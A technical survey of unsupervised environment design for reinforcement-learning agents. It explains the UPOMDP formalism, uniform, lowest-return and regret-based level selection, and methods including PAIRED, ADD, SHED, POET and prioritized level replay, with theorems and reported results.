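# Unsupervised environment design: generating environments that train and test learned agents

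## Adjustable environments and three rules for choosing levels

Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods in which a program chooses or builds a learning agent's environments, using the agent's performance to decide which come next. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem and formalized it mathematically in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer who trains a warehouse robot in simulation does not know how the objects will lie in the bin, and writing down every arrangement that might matter takes a long time and still misses some. They proposed that the developer instead supply an environment with some settings left open, which an algorithm then fills in. The design is "unsupervised" only in the sense that no person picks the environments, though a person still decides what counts as success.

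Most of these methods are designed to train agents, but they can also search for environments where a trained agent fails. In both uses, the program often ends up looking for failures, and not all failures are equally useful. Some show something the agent cannot do, while others happen in a maze with no path to the goal, where any agent would fail. Which kind the program finds depends mainly on its rule for choosing levels.

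### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward at each step. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action; in current work it is usually a neural network. The return is the total reward from one attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, writes it as $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It begins with a more or less random policy, and after each batch of attempts the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward than expected.

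A grid maze from the experiments of Dennis and colleagues will serve as a running example. The grid is 15 by 15 tiles, including a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles inside. The agent sees a 5 by 5 patch of tiles and knows which way it is facing. If it reaches the goal at step $M$ out of an allowed $T$, its reward is $1 - 0.9 \cdot M/T$, which is close to 1 for a quick arrival and 0.1 for an arrival on the last step. If it never reaches the goal, its reward is 0.

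An agent trained for long enough in one such maze may learn that maze's turns and little else. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes trained agents as brittle, often failing in environments only slightly different from the ones they trained in. The obvious remedy is to vary the maze, but it is hard to decide how.

### An environment with parts left open

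The standard model of a task like the maze is the partially observable Markov decision process, "partially observable" because the agent gets only a glimpse of the true state of things. Dennis and colleagues added one ingredient, a set of free parameters, and called the result an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. It has eight components, $\langle A, O, \Theta, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle$:

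| Symbol | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | the actions open to the agent | turn left, turn right, step forward |
| $O$ | the observations it can receive | the 5-by-5 patch and its own direction |
| $\Theta$ | the free parameters | where the walls, the goal and the start go |
| $S$ | the states, including whatever the agent cannot see | the whole map with the agent's position on it |
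| $\mathcal{T}$ | the transition function: how likely each next state is, given the state, the action and the parameters | a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was |
| $\mathcal{I}$ | the observation function, from states to observations | cuts the visible patch out of the map |
| $\mathcal{R}$ | the reward function | pays on arrival at the goal |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor | 0.995 |

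Fixing the free parameters at some value $\theta$ turns the model into an ordinary, complete task, such as one particular maze. Jiang and colleagues call this a level, and *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) likens the underspecified environment to a level editor. The parameters can also control features other than walls. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) mentions friction coefficients in a physics task, and Samvelyan mentions the shape of a race track. Dennis and colleagues let the parameters change at every step, so a single level can be a sequence of extra forces acting on a simulated robot.

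A start, a goal and 50 walls can be placed on the maze's 169 tiles in more than $10^{47}$ ways, so a generator has to choose among these levels. The generator can be a random sampler, a trained network, an editing procedure or a language model. Formally, it is a function $\Lambda$ that takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. Because the policy is an input, the levels can change as the agent learns, and the resulting sequence of training levels is called a curriculum.

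The definition allows levels that cannot be solved. For example, a generator that can put walls anywhere can produce a maze whose goal is completely walled in.

### Uniform sampling, lowest return, highest regret

Write $U_\theta(\pi)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ gets on level $\theta$, averaged over luck. The least demanding way to choose levels is to draw them at random from a fixed distribution, the same one whatever the agent can do:

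$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\Theta)$$

This is domain randomisation, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a generator that receives the same payoff for every level and so favours none. Roboticists have used it with some success to transfer policies from simulation to physical machines. It does poorly in the maze because randomly scattered walls hardly ever line up into corridors, so the agent trains mostly on loose blocks and very rarely on actual mazes.

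A lowest-return adversary goes to the other extreme and picks the level where the agent does worst:

$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} U_\theta(\pi)$$

The papers call this minimax. Control engineers and reinforcement-learning researchers used it well before 2020, usually by training a policy against an opponent that disturbs it.

Dennis and colleagues proposed to maximise regret instead, the shortfall between what the agent gets on a level and the best that any policy could get there:

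$$\theta = \arg\max_{\theta} \big[\, U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi) \,\big]$$

Here $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that one level. It may be hopeless everywhere else.

Take three mazes and one half-trained agent. The numbers are invented, but they fit the maze's reward formula.

| Level | Best return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Hard maze | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
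| Sealed maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring the discount, a return of 0.9 means reaching the goal after a ninth of the allowed steps, and 0.7 means after a third. The agent's return of 0.1 in the hard maze could mean that it always reaches the goal on the last allowed step, or that it finds the short route once in seven attempts and fails the rest.

Uniform sampling picks each level with probability one third. The lowest-return adversary compares returns of 0.85, 0.10 and 0 and picks the sealed maze. It keeps picking that maze because no amount of training can raise the return above 0. The agent never reaches a goal there, so the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The regret seeker compares regrets of 0.05, 0.60 and 0 and picks the hard maze. If training then raises the agent's return there to 0.68, regret drops to 0.02 and the regret seeker switches to the open room, where regret is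 0.05. It never picks the sealed maze, because regret there stays at 0.

Calculating regret requires the values in the "best return" column. For a grid maze, a program can compute them. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, find the shortest path from start to goal and convert its length into a return. Where no path exists, the best return is 0. In most other environments the true value is unknown, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so a regret seeker has to use an estimate. PAIRED, the algorithm of Dennis and colleagues, gets its estimate from a second agent. An error in the estimate can remove the advantage of using regret. If the sealed maze is mistakenly given a best return of 0.8, its estimated regret is also 0.8, which ranks it above the hard maze.

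### Laplace, Wald and Savage

The three rules are related to older rules in decision theory for decisions under ignorance, in which someone knows the possible states of the world and how good each action would be in each state, but has no probabilities for the states. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied criteria for such choices axiomatically, and Dennis and colleagues borrow his terminology. They treat the policy as the action and the level that the agent will meet as the unknown state of the world.

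Domain randomisation then corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason: with no ground for thinking one level likelier than another, treat them all as equally likely and take the policy with the best average. The lowest-return adversary corresponds to Wald's maximin principle, which selects the policy whose worst return is highest, $\max_\pi \min_\theta U_\theta(\pi)$. Regret seeking corresponds to Savage's minimax regret, which selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

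$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \big[\, U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi) \,\big]$$

The sealed maze wastes training time under Wald's rule and, worse, stops the rule from distinguishing between policies. Failure in the maze gives a return of 0, the lowest possible, so once the set of levels contains one sealed maze, every policy has a worst return of 0. The expert then ties with the policy that spins on the spot. Beukman and colleagues give a numerical example of the same problem, in which maximin ranks an action with outcomes of −100, −90 and −90 equal to one with outcomes of −100, −2 and 0, because only the −100 counts. Under Savage's rule, a sealed maze adds a regret of 0 for every policy, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Under Laplace's rule, it shrinks every policy's average by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged, though some draws are wasted.

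A two-player game connects Wald's and Savage's rules, which choose policies, to a generator, which chooses levels. The generator gains the agent's regret, and the agent loses the same amount. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and at an equilibrium of this game the agent plays a minimax regret policy. The agent does not need to compute regret. The best return on a level does not depend on what the agent does, so raising the agent's return on a given level lowers its regret by the same amount.

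Dennis and colleagues also prove a more general correspondence between generators and rankings of policies. One policy totally dominates another if its worst return on any level is higher than the other's best. In finite environments with deterministic policies, consider rankings that never place a totally dominated policy above the one that dominates it, and that tie policies with the same certain outcome. For every such ranking, some generator reproduces it exactly when each policy is scored by its average return on the levels the generator gives it. Choosing a generator therefore means choosing how to act when the agent's future levels are unknown.

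For minimax regret, the matching generator mixes the policy's highest-regret level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that make the policy's average return equal a constant minus its (rescaled) largest regret. Always choosing the highest-regret level would not work. A policy can have both a high return and a high regret on the same level, so returns on that level alone would rank policies in the wrong order.

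### When minimax regret guarantees success

Theorem 1 of Dennis and colleagues is the argument for Savage's rule over the other two. Suppose that every outcome is either a success, with a reward between $S_{min}$ and $S_{max}$, or a failure, with a reward between $F_{min}$ and $F_{max}$. Suppose also that the gap between the worst success and the best failure, $S_{min} - F_{max}$, is larger than the spread of rewards within either group, and that a single policy succeeds on every level where any policy can. Then every minimax regret policy succeeds on all of those levels.

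To prove this, let $C$ be the gap and consider a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. On a solvable level, its regret is at most the spread among successful returns, which is less than $C$. On an unsolvable level every policy fails, so its regret is at most the spread among failing returns, which is also less than $C$. Its largest regret is therefore below $C$, and so is that of any minimax regret policy. A policy that fails on some solvable level gets at most $F_{max}$ there, while the best return is at least $S_{min}$. It therefore has regret of at least $C$ and cannot be a minimax regret policy.

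Neither of the other rules has this property, as two small examples in the same paper show. In the first, a score of 75 or more counts as success. Policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks A, which never succeeds, because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. Minimax regret picks B, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for A. The second example has five levels. Policy A earns 75 on all of them, and each of five rivals earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each rival. Averaging picks a rival, 80 to 75, even though that rival fails on a level that A solves. Minimax regret picks A, whose regret is 25 on every level, while each rival's largest regret is 100. Changing the weights on the levels does not make averaging pick A, because A still scores 75 and the mean score of the five rivals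 is still 80, so at least one rival always beats A.

The maze environment itself breaks the theorem's condition on rewards. Success there gives a return between 0.1 and nearly 1 and failure gives 0, so the gap between failure and the worst success is only 0.1, while successful returns spread over about 0.9. Suppose two mazes look alike from the start, but one has a nearby goal and a best return of 0.9, and the other has a distant goal and a best return of 0.3. A policy that searches methodically gets 0.4 in the near maze and 0.3 in the far one. A policy that dashes gets 0.9 in the near maze but runs out of time in the far one. The searcher's largest regret is 0.5 and the dasher's is 0.3, so of these two, minimax regret picks the dasher, which fails a solvable level.

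A smaller time penalty would fix this. If the return for success is $1 - b \cdot M/T$, the condition holds for any $b$ below one half. With $b = 0.4$, the largest regret is about 0.22 for the searcher and 0.69 for the dasher. Dennis and colleagues do give a reason to keep some time penalty. When the agent fails a level outright, its regret equals the best possible return, which is higher where the path to the goal is shorter. Maximizing regret therefore favors the easiest level that the agent cannot yet solve. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* attributes this argument to Theorem 1, but it is a separate, informal argument. The theorem concerns which policy minimax regret selects and does not address the difficulty of levels.

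The proof does not apply if no single policy succeeds everywhere, as in Beukman and colleagues' T-shaped mazes, which look alike but need opposite turns. A minimax regret policy still exists and keeps the largest regret as small as possible, but this no longer implies success.

Randomized policies cause a subtler problem. In the five-level example, a policy that picks one of the five risky rivals at random at the start of each attempt has an average return of 80 on every level, so its regret is 20, lower than A's 25. Minimax regret therefore favours this policy, which fails one attempt in five, over A, which never fails. This does not contradict the theorem, because average returns can fall anywhere between failure and success, which violates the first assumption that outcomes sort into two classes. But the later literature uses averages. *TRACED* (2025), for instance, defines the return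 on a level as an expectation over the randomness of both the environment and the policy.

Theorem 1 concerns the policy that minimax regret would select, but training still has to reach that policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states explicitly that success on all solvable levels is guaranteed only if the agent and generator reach a Nash equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues concede that learning with several agents may not converge.

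### Training an agent and testing a finished one

A training level is useful if it improves the agent's policy. The agent must be able to do better on the level than it does now, and it must find the better behaviour often enough for the algorithm to learn from it. Occasional useless levels are tolerable, since a sealed maze among thousands of good ones wastes only a little computing time and nobody ever looks at it. The agent is evaluated separately after training. Dennis and colleagues tested their agents by zero-shot transfer, that is, on levels absent from training, including mazes designed by hand.

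In testing, the policy stays fixed and each reported level is itself the evidence. Dennis and colleagues hoped that generated environments might reveal troublesome cases before an agent goes into use. Samvelyan's thesis contains both a method that builds a training curriculum for two-player games and a testing method, MADRID, that searches for situations in which a trained football-playing agent makes mistakes. A tester who reports a failure needs to show that the level is solvable, for example with a computed path or another policy that solved it. The tester also needs enough repeated attempts to rule out bad luck, and a reward function that works as intended on that level. The agent doesn't have to be able to learn from the level, so a solvable maze in which it has never reached the goal may be the best finding a test produces, even though it is a poor place to train.

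Uniform sampling is often a weak way to train, but it is the only one of the three rules that directly measures how often the agent fails under the chosen distribution. However, it takes about a million draws to find a weakness confined to one level in a million. A regret seeker can find that weakness much sooner, but it doesn't measure how common such failures are. The lowest-return adversary becomes more useful once the impossible levels are removed. Without the sealed maze in the table, it picks the hard maze, just as the regret seeker does. It is still biased towards levels where even the best possible return is low. If the table also included a very long maze where the best return is 0.15 and the agent gets 0.08, the lowest-return adversary would choose it over the hard maze, even though the agent is only 0.07 short of the best possible return there and 0.60 short in the hard maze.

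## PAIRED: using a second agent to show that a level can be solved

In PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, Dennis and colleagues use a second agent's score in place of the best possible return on a level. The protagonist is the agent the developer wants to train. The antagonist attempts the same levels, and its success in reaching a goal shows that a path exists. Much of the trouble with PAIRED arises because the antagonist's failure doesn't show that a level is impossible, since an agent early in training fails in hard mazes as well as in those where the goal can't be reached.

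### One round of training

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once, all from random starting points. In the maze, a round goes like this:

1. The generator builds a level one object at a time. It receives the whole grid, a step counter and 50 random numbers, which allow it to build different mazes from the same blank grid. Its first action places the agent, its second places the goal, and each of the next 50 places a wall on one of the 169 inner tiles. A wall on an occupied tile has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls.
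2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the finished level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return:

$$\widehat{\text{regret}} = \max_i U_\theta(\tau^A_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} U_\theta(\tau^P_i)$$

Here $\tau^A_i$ and $\tau^P_i$ are the two agents' $i$-th attempts, out of $M$ each.

4. The generator and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. A reinforcement-learning update then adjusts all three networks.

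Dennis and colleagues found that taking the antagonist's best attempt made the signal less noisy. This is reasonable in a maze without random events, where reaching the goal once shows that a path exists. But it overestimates regret when luck decides the outcome. Suppose a door opens on half of all attempts, whatever the agent does, and an open door is worth 1. True regret is 0, because no policy can do better than 0.5 on average. But with four attempts each, the antagonist's best return averages 0.94 and the protagonist's mean return averages 0.5, so the generator receives an average reward of about 0.44.

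The rewards in step 4 come from the published pseudocode, which the experiments did not always follow. The generator always learned from regret, but in one set of experiments both agents learned from the maze's own reward. Protagonists trained this way solved longer mazes than protagonists that learned from regret. Dennis and colleagues suspect that regret is too noisy a reward for an agent, since it varies with the other agent's luck, but they still used regret-trained agents in their transfer tests.

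### Why easy failures earn the most

Suppose the protagonist fails two mazes every time, while the antagonist solves one in a tenth of the allowed steps and the other in six tenths. The maze's reward formula gives the antagonist 0.91 for the first and 0.46 for the second. The protagonist gets 0 in both, so the generator gets the same rewards as the antagonist, almost twice as much for the shorter maze as for the longer one. Once the protagonist has learned the shorter maze, the generator gets more reward for the longer one, so the curriculum should get harder as the protagonist improves.

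The argument needs a reward that falls with time. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a case without one in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. The agent faces a chain of subtasks and gets a reward only for completing the whole chain, and every chain the generator can build is solvable. The best return is then the same for every chain, so maximizing regret means minimizing the agent's return. A beginner's chance of finishing by trial and error shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. If it halves with each subtask, the beginner finishes a chain of three one time in eight and a chain of ten about one time in a thousand. Maximizing exact regret would therefore lead the generator to build the longest chain it can. Gur, Jaques and colleagues conclude that this could slow learning even more than random levels would.

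### What the equilibrium theorem requires

Theorem 2 of Dennis and colleagues connects PAIRED to Savage's rule. Suppose that the protagonist, the antagonist and the generator are at a Nash equilibrium, and that the antagonist and the generator together are playing a best response to the protagonist. Then the protagonist's policy satisfies

$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi^P} \max_{\pi^A,\, \theta} \big[\, U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi^P) \,\big]$$

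This is minimax regret, because the inner maximum makes the antagonist the best policy for whichever level the generator picks. The proof treats the antagonist and the generator as one player whose gain equals the protagonist's loss, so the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies.

The theorem requires the antagonist and generator to respond *together* because, at an ordinary Nash equilibrium, two players could still gain by changing at the same time. For example, if neither agent ever moves and the generator always builds the sealed maze, no player can gain by changing alone. The agents have no path to the goal, and the generator can't do better with another maze because motionless agents score 0 everywhere. This is a Nash equilibrium even though the protagonist has learned nothing. The extra condition excludes it because the generator and antagonist would both gain if the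 generator switched to an open room while the antagonist started walking to the goal.

Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is also true of two agents that never move. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so estimated regret at equilibrium cannot be above zero. The generator would switch to any level with higher regret, so no level can have regret above zero.

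Training may not reach either kind of equilibrium, because each network learns in small steps while the other two keep changing. Gur, Jaques and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) that in this case PAIRED only pushes the protagonist to match the antagonist, and that the curriculum stalls if the antagonist stops improving.

To test a trained agent, a developer could freeze it as the protagonist. The antagonist and the generator would then share one reward against a fixed opponent, and the antagonist would demonstrate a path through every maze it solved. The 2020 experiments did not include this setup, since their protagonists kept learning throughout.

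### Mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random levels and with a lowest-return adversary, which used the same generator without the antagonist and rewarded it with the negative of the protagonist's mean return. During training, only PAIRED's generator kept lengthening the path to the goal, and only its protagonists kept solving longer mazes. Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

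| Test level | PAIRED | Lowest-return adversary | Random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each cell covers 50 attempts, so PAIRED succeeded 20 times in one and 9 times in the other. All three methods did well on easier test levels with unfamiliar numbers of scattered blocks, although the lowest-return adversary did worse than the other two when there were 50 blocks.

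Later work did not reproduce PAIRED's advantage over random levels. In *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, Chung, Lee and colleagues trained agents with a slightly larger field of view for 250 million steps in mazes with up to 60 walls. Agents trained on random levels succeeded 74% of the time on Labyrinth and 36% on Maze, compared with 74% and 6% for agents trained with PAIRED.

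In their second experiment of 2020, Dennis and colleagues used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and had the generator apply extra torques to its joints at every step. They limited these torques at first to a tenth of the robot's own strength and raised the limit to full strength over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the lowest-return adversary could make the task impossible, and it drove the hopper's return to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator also lowered the return but left the task feasible, because the antagonist faced the same torques and a disturbance that defeated both agents gave the generator no reward. When the researchers later varied the robot's mass and friction, the policies from PAIRED performed better.

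### When both agents fail

In the hard maze from the earlier invented example, the best return is 0.7 and the protagonist gets 0.1. If the antagonist takes the short route and gets 0.7, the estimated regret is 0.6, which is correct. If the antagonist also gets only 0.1 on its best attempt, the estimate is 0, the same as for the sealed maze, which is impossible to solve. The generator then gets a higher reward for the open room, where a regret of 0.05 remains.

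This matters most early in training, when both agents fail on almost every level. Gur and colleagues observe that a generator that gets zero reward whatever it builds has no signal to make its levels easier, so it does no better than random sampling.

Dennis and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried a different generator, which went through the grid tile by tile and placed the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. With this generator, agents solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the version they kept. They attribute this to the untrained generator being more likely to produce impossible mazes, which left the agents with nothing to learn from and the generator with no regret to maximize. They suggest making sure that a generator can produce solvable levels before it is trained.

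### Web pages from ready-made parts

Gur and colleagues (2021) move PAIRED from mazes to small websites, where agents learn to log in, fill in forms or book flights. The generator chooses the number of pages, then repeatedly picks one of 40 components, such as a navigation bar, drop-down menu or shopping cart, and a page to put it on. Of these components, 26 add a task to the agent's instructions, and the other 14 are distractions. Building pages from single elements would be more flexible, but many of the pages would be broken. For example, if a "First Name" label ended up above the box for the user name, the agent couldn't tell what belongs in the box.

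Ready-made parts rule out impossible sites before any agent plays. The second agent therefore no longer has to show that a level can be solved, and serves only to measure how hard it is. Gur and colleagues also dropped the fixed roles. Whichever agent does better on a site counts as the antagonist there, and regret is its return minus the average of the two:

$$\max(R^A, R^P) - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P)$$

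This equals half the gap between the agents, whichever is ahead. If one agent gets stuck and the other overtakes it, the generator still has a gap to maximize. The 2022 method, CoDE, uses a population of agents and compares their average returns, which also reduces the effect of lucky attempts.

Neither version helps when all agents fail alike. Gur and colleagues give the example of a shop's home page with many elements, only one of which leads to the customer's account. Every agent clicks on the wrong things and scores about equally badly, so regret is tiny. They therefore gave the generator an additional reward for difficulty, which CoDE defines as

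$$\big(\mathbb{1}[R > \beta] - \mathbb{1}[R < \delta]\big)\, \frac{N}{N_{max}}$$

where $R$ is the best agent's return, $N$ is the number of components on the site, and $\beta$ and $\delta$ are the thresholds for success and failure. If the best agent succeeds, the generator earns more for a larger site. If the best agent fails, a larger site costs it more. The generator thus has a reason to simplify its sites in the very cases where regret gives it none.

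Agents trained with the 2021 method succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on some test tasks they had never seen. Gur and colleagues report a success rate of about 90% for CoDE on the hardest tasks, four times that of the best competing method.

Dennis and colleagues had already found that flexible roles did worse than a fixed antagonist in the maze. They point out that an antagonist whose identity keeps changing cannot coordinate with the generator, and Theorem 2 requires that coordination. Flexible roles may have done better in the web experiments because those used the difficulty reward and had no impossible levels.

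### A generator that repeats itself

The generator is also hard to train because it makes dozens of decisions before it receives a single reward, and the reward does not indicate which walls were responsible. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* describes a common result, entropy collapse, in which the generator settles on a narrow set of designs before training is over. In the maze experiments, the generator used fewer and fewer walls until its grids were nearly empty.

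PAIRED failed differently on a car-racing task, in which the generator places 12 control points that define a closed track. The generator found simple round tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. Estimated regret stayed high, so the generator kept making them, but the protagonist learned nothing from them and still could not drive them after five million steps. The tracks would be useful in a test because they expose a real weakness in the protagonist, which consistently fails on them even though they are easy and another agent has driven them.

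The same paper tests two fixes. An entropy bonus rewards all three networks for keeping their choices varied. Behaviour cloning adds a penalty when the protagonist's action probabilities differ from the antagonist's, so the protagonist can learn from an agent that already solves the level. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The maze columns below give the average success rate on 12 test mazes, and the last column gives the average return on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

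| Method | Mazes, trained with 25 walls | Mazes, trained with 0–60 walls | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| with entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| with one-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| with two-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| with bonus and one-way cloning | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| with bonus and two-way cloning | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Replay method | 0.64 | 0.61 | 531 |

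The replay method, which reuses high-scoring random levels, is Robust PLR in the first and third columns and ACCEL in the second.

The entropy bonus accounts for most of the improvement. Cloning without it helps in some cases and hurts in others, and the best combination is different in each column. The settings were also specific to each environment, and the tuning used three of the test mazes and three of the test tracks, so the best figures probably overstate performance a little. Cloning also has a drawback in principle, because it makes the two agents more alike and estimated regret depends entirely on the difference between them.

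Another experiment in that paper helps separate the effect of the regret estimate from that of the generator. It replaced the trained generator with ACCEL's random edits to stored levels but still scored levels by the difference between two agents. This version had a success rate of 0.50, compared with 0.61 for ACCEL, which scores levels from a single agent's prediction errors. The first figure has a standard error of 0.14, so this is weak evidence that using a second agent made the level scores worse, and there is no sign that it made them better.

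### Diffusion guided by predicted regret

ADD, a method by Chung and colleagues, replaces the reinforcement-learning generator with a diffusion model and needs no second agent. A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into a sample by removing a little noise at a time. They train it once, on ten million random mazes, before the agent starts to learn. Another network, the environment critic, learns to predict the range of returns that the current agent would get on a given level. As the diffusion model generates a maze, each step also shifts the maze toward higher predicted regret.

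Ideally, ADD generates levels with probability proportional to $\exp(\omega \cdot \text{regret})$. In the maze, $\omega$ is 5, so a level with a regret of 0.6 would be about 20 times as likely as one with a regret of 0. Levels with low regret still appear sometimes, which keeps the generator from producing only a few designs. When Chung and colleagues mapped the mazes from each method, ADD's covered a much larger area than PAIRED's, which clustered in one small region.

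ADD's agents solved 85% of attempts on 12 test mazes, compared with 72% for ACCEL, 64% for random levels and 59% for PAIRED. ADD needed only half as much training to match ACCEL, which spends many of its steps scoring levels without updating the policy. The diffusion model without regret guidance reached only 63%, so the improvement comes from the guidance. Scores from different papers are not comparable. PAIRED's 59% is nearly three times the 21% in the table above, although both papers trained it for 250 million steps and apparently tested it on the same 12 mazes. One visible difference is that Chung and colleagues always let the generator place up to 60 walls, whereas the earlier experiments drew a new limit between 0 and 60 each time.

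In a second task, a two-legged robot walks over stumps, stairs and pits. Random terrain is much too hard for an untrained agent, and ADD's levels became easier during training. With every other method, the returns on training levels stayed at or below zero.

The weak point is again the regret estimate. ADD calculates regret in the maze as the average of the top 15% of predicted returns minus the average of all of them, so it uses the agent's own best predicted returns in place of the best policy's return. If the agent never solves a maze, an accurate critic predicts only returns of 0, and the estimated regret is 0, as it would be for a sealed maze. PAIRED's antagonist might at least solve a maze that the protagonist can't. Luck inflates the estimate here too. On the level with the door that opens half the time, the top predicted returns are 1 and the average is 0.5, so the estimated regret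 is 0.5 when it should be 0. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no tight bound on the gap between estimated and true regret.

After training, ADD can also generate levels of a chosen difficulty if the developer replaces regret with the probability of a particular return. Chung and colleagues suggest using this to build benchmarks. At the hardest setting, however, ADD aims for the lowest return, as a lowest-return adversary does, and the mazes it generates have no path to the goal. Anyone building a benchmark this way would have to check each maze for a path before using it.

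### Rewarding the generator for progress

*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) presents SHED, a method that does not use regret. The generator is a teacher that receives the agent's scores on 10 or 15 fixed evaluation levels and chooses the next training level. The agent trains on that level and then repeats the evaluation. The teacher's reward is the total improvement in the scores, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven across the evaluation levels. The agent learns little from an impossible level, so the teacher gets little reward for choosing one and can learn to avoid such levels without an estimate of the best return.

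This makes feedback slow to collect, since the agent has to train on a level before the teacher receives a reward for it. Li and colleagues therefore train a diffusion model to predict how a level will change an agent's scores, and add its predictions to the teacher's real experience. They tested SHED on a lunar-landing task, the two-legged walker and a maze, limiting each agent to 50 training levels. Over five runs, SHED's agents had the highest average scores on unseen levels in all three tasks, while PAIRED's results varied widely. Without the synthetic data, the method only matched ACCEL in two of the tasks.

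The test conditions suited SHED. By the end, its teacher had trained on about 2,500 levels with a succession of agents, each starting from scratch. ACCEL kept its stored levels from one agent to the next, but each agent received only 1,000 policy updates, compared with 30,000 in ACCEL's original experiments. The initial work of training SHED's teacher makes sense for a developer who plans to train many similar agents.

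SHED also depends heavily on its evaluation levels. Li and colleagues found that choosing them at random sometimes worked as well or better, but risked including unsolvable levels. Their proof that a finite set of levels is enough to represent an agent's abilities assumes that a small change to a level changes performance only slightly. That is plausible for the roughness of a terrain but false for a maze built wall by wall, where one extra wall can seal off the goal. In their maze task, the teacher sets only broad features such as size and structure, and ChatGPT draws the maze. They expect the method to become less efficient when the teacher has many parameters to control, as PAIRED's generator does.

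## Replaying and editing levels: prioritized level replay and ACCEL

PAIRED's generator has to learn to build good levels while the agents that play them keep changing. Another family of methods has no trained generator. These methods sample levels at random, score each one from the agent's attempt at it, store the highest-scoring levels in a buffer, and train the agent on those again. Since the sampling isn't learned, their success depends on the score and on the rule for choosing which levels to replay.

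### POET and its hand-set limits

A system older than PAIRED already stored levels and altered them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged robots to cross terrain with stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. POET keeps up to 20 terrains at a time, each with its own neural network to control the robot. It starts with flat ground and an untrained network, and then repeats three operations:

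1. It trains each network a little further on its own terrain.
2. Every so often it copies some terrains and changes them slightly, for example by widening the gaps.
3. Every so often it tries each network on the other terrains. If a visiting network does better than the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues count a terrain as solved when the robot reaches the end with at least 230 points. POET can make altered copies of a terrain once that terrain's network scores 200. It keeps a copy only if the score there lies between 50 and 300, which excludes terrains that are too hard for now or too easy. When the list is full, POET removes the oldest terrain.

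These limits make sense only for this reward function. In the maze, where no return exceeds 1, they would reject every level. Meeting the lower limit also doesn't show that a terrain can be crossed. Finishing a flat course earns a little over 300 points, so a robot that walks halfway and stops at a gap too wide to cross would score around 150, and POET would keep the terrain.

The terrains that POET solves, however, are known to be solvable, because a network has crossed them. Many of them are hard. Wang and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on three of these terrains, five times each, and none scored above 40. The networks learned to stop before the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. About half of POET's attempts to replace a terrain's network with one from another terrain succeeded, and without such transfers POET solved no terrain in the hardest category.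 In one case, a network on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy moved to a terrain with small stumps learned to stand up, then returned to the flat ground and eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching gait.

Each run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores and produced a collection of specialist agents, none of which could handle all the terrains.

### Prioritized level replay

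*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) replaced hand-set limits with a score based on the agent's own learning. Many reinforcement-learning agents learn both a policy and a value function, which predicts the return the agent will get from its current state. After each attempt at a level, the program compares these predictions with what happened and uses the average size of the error as the level's score.

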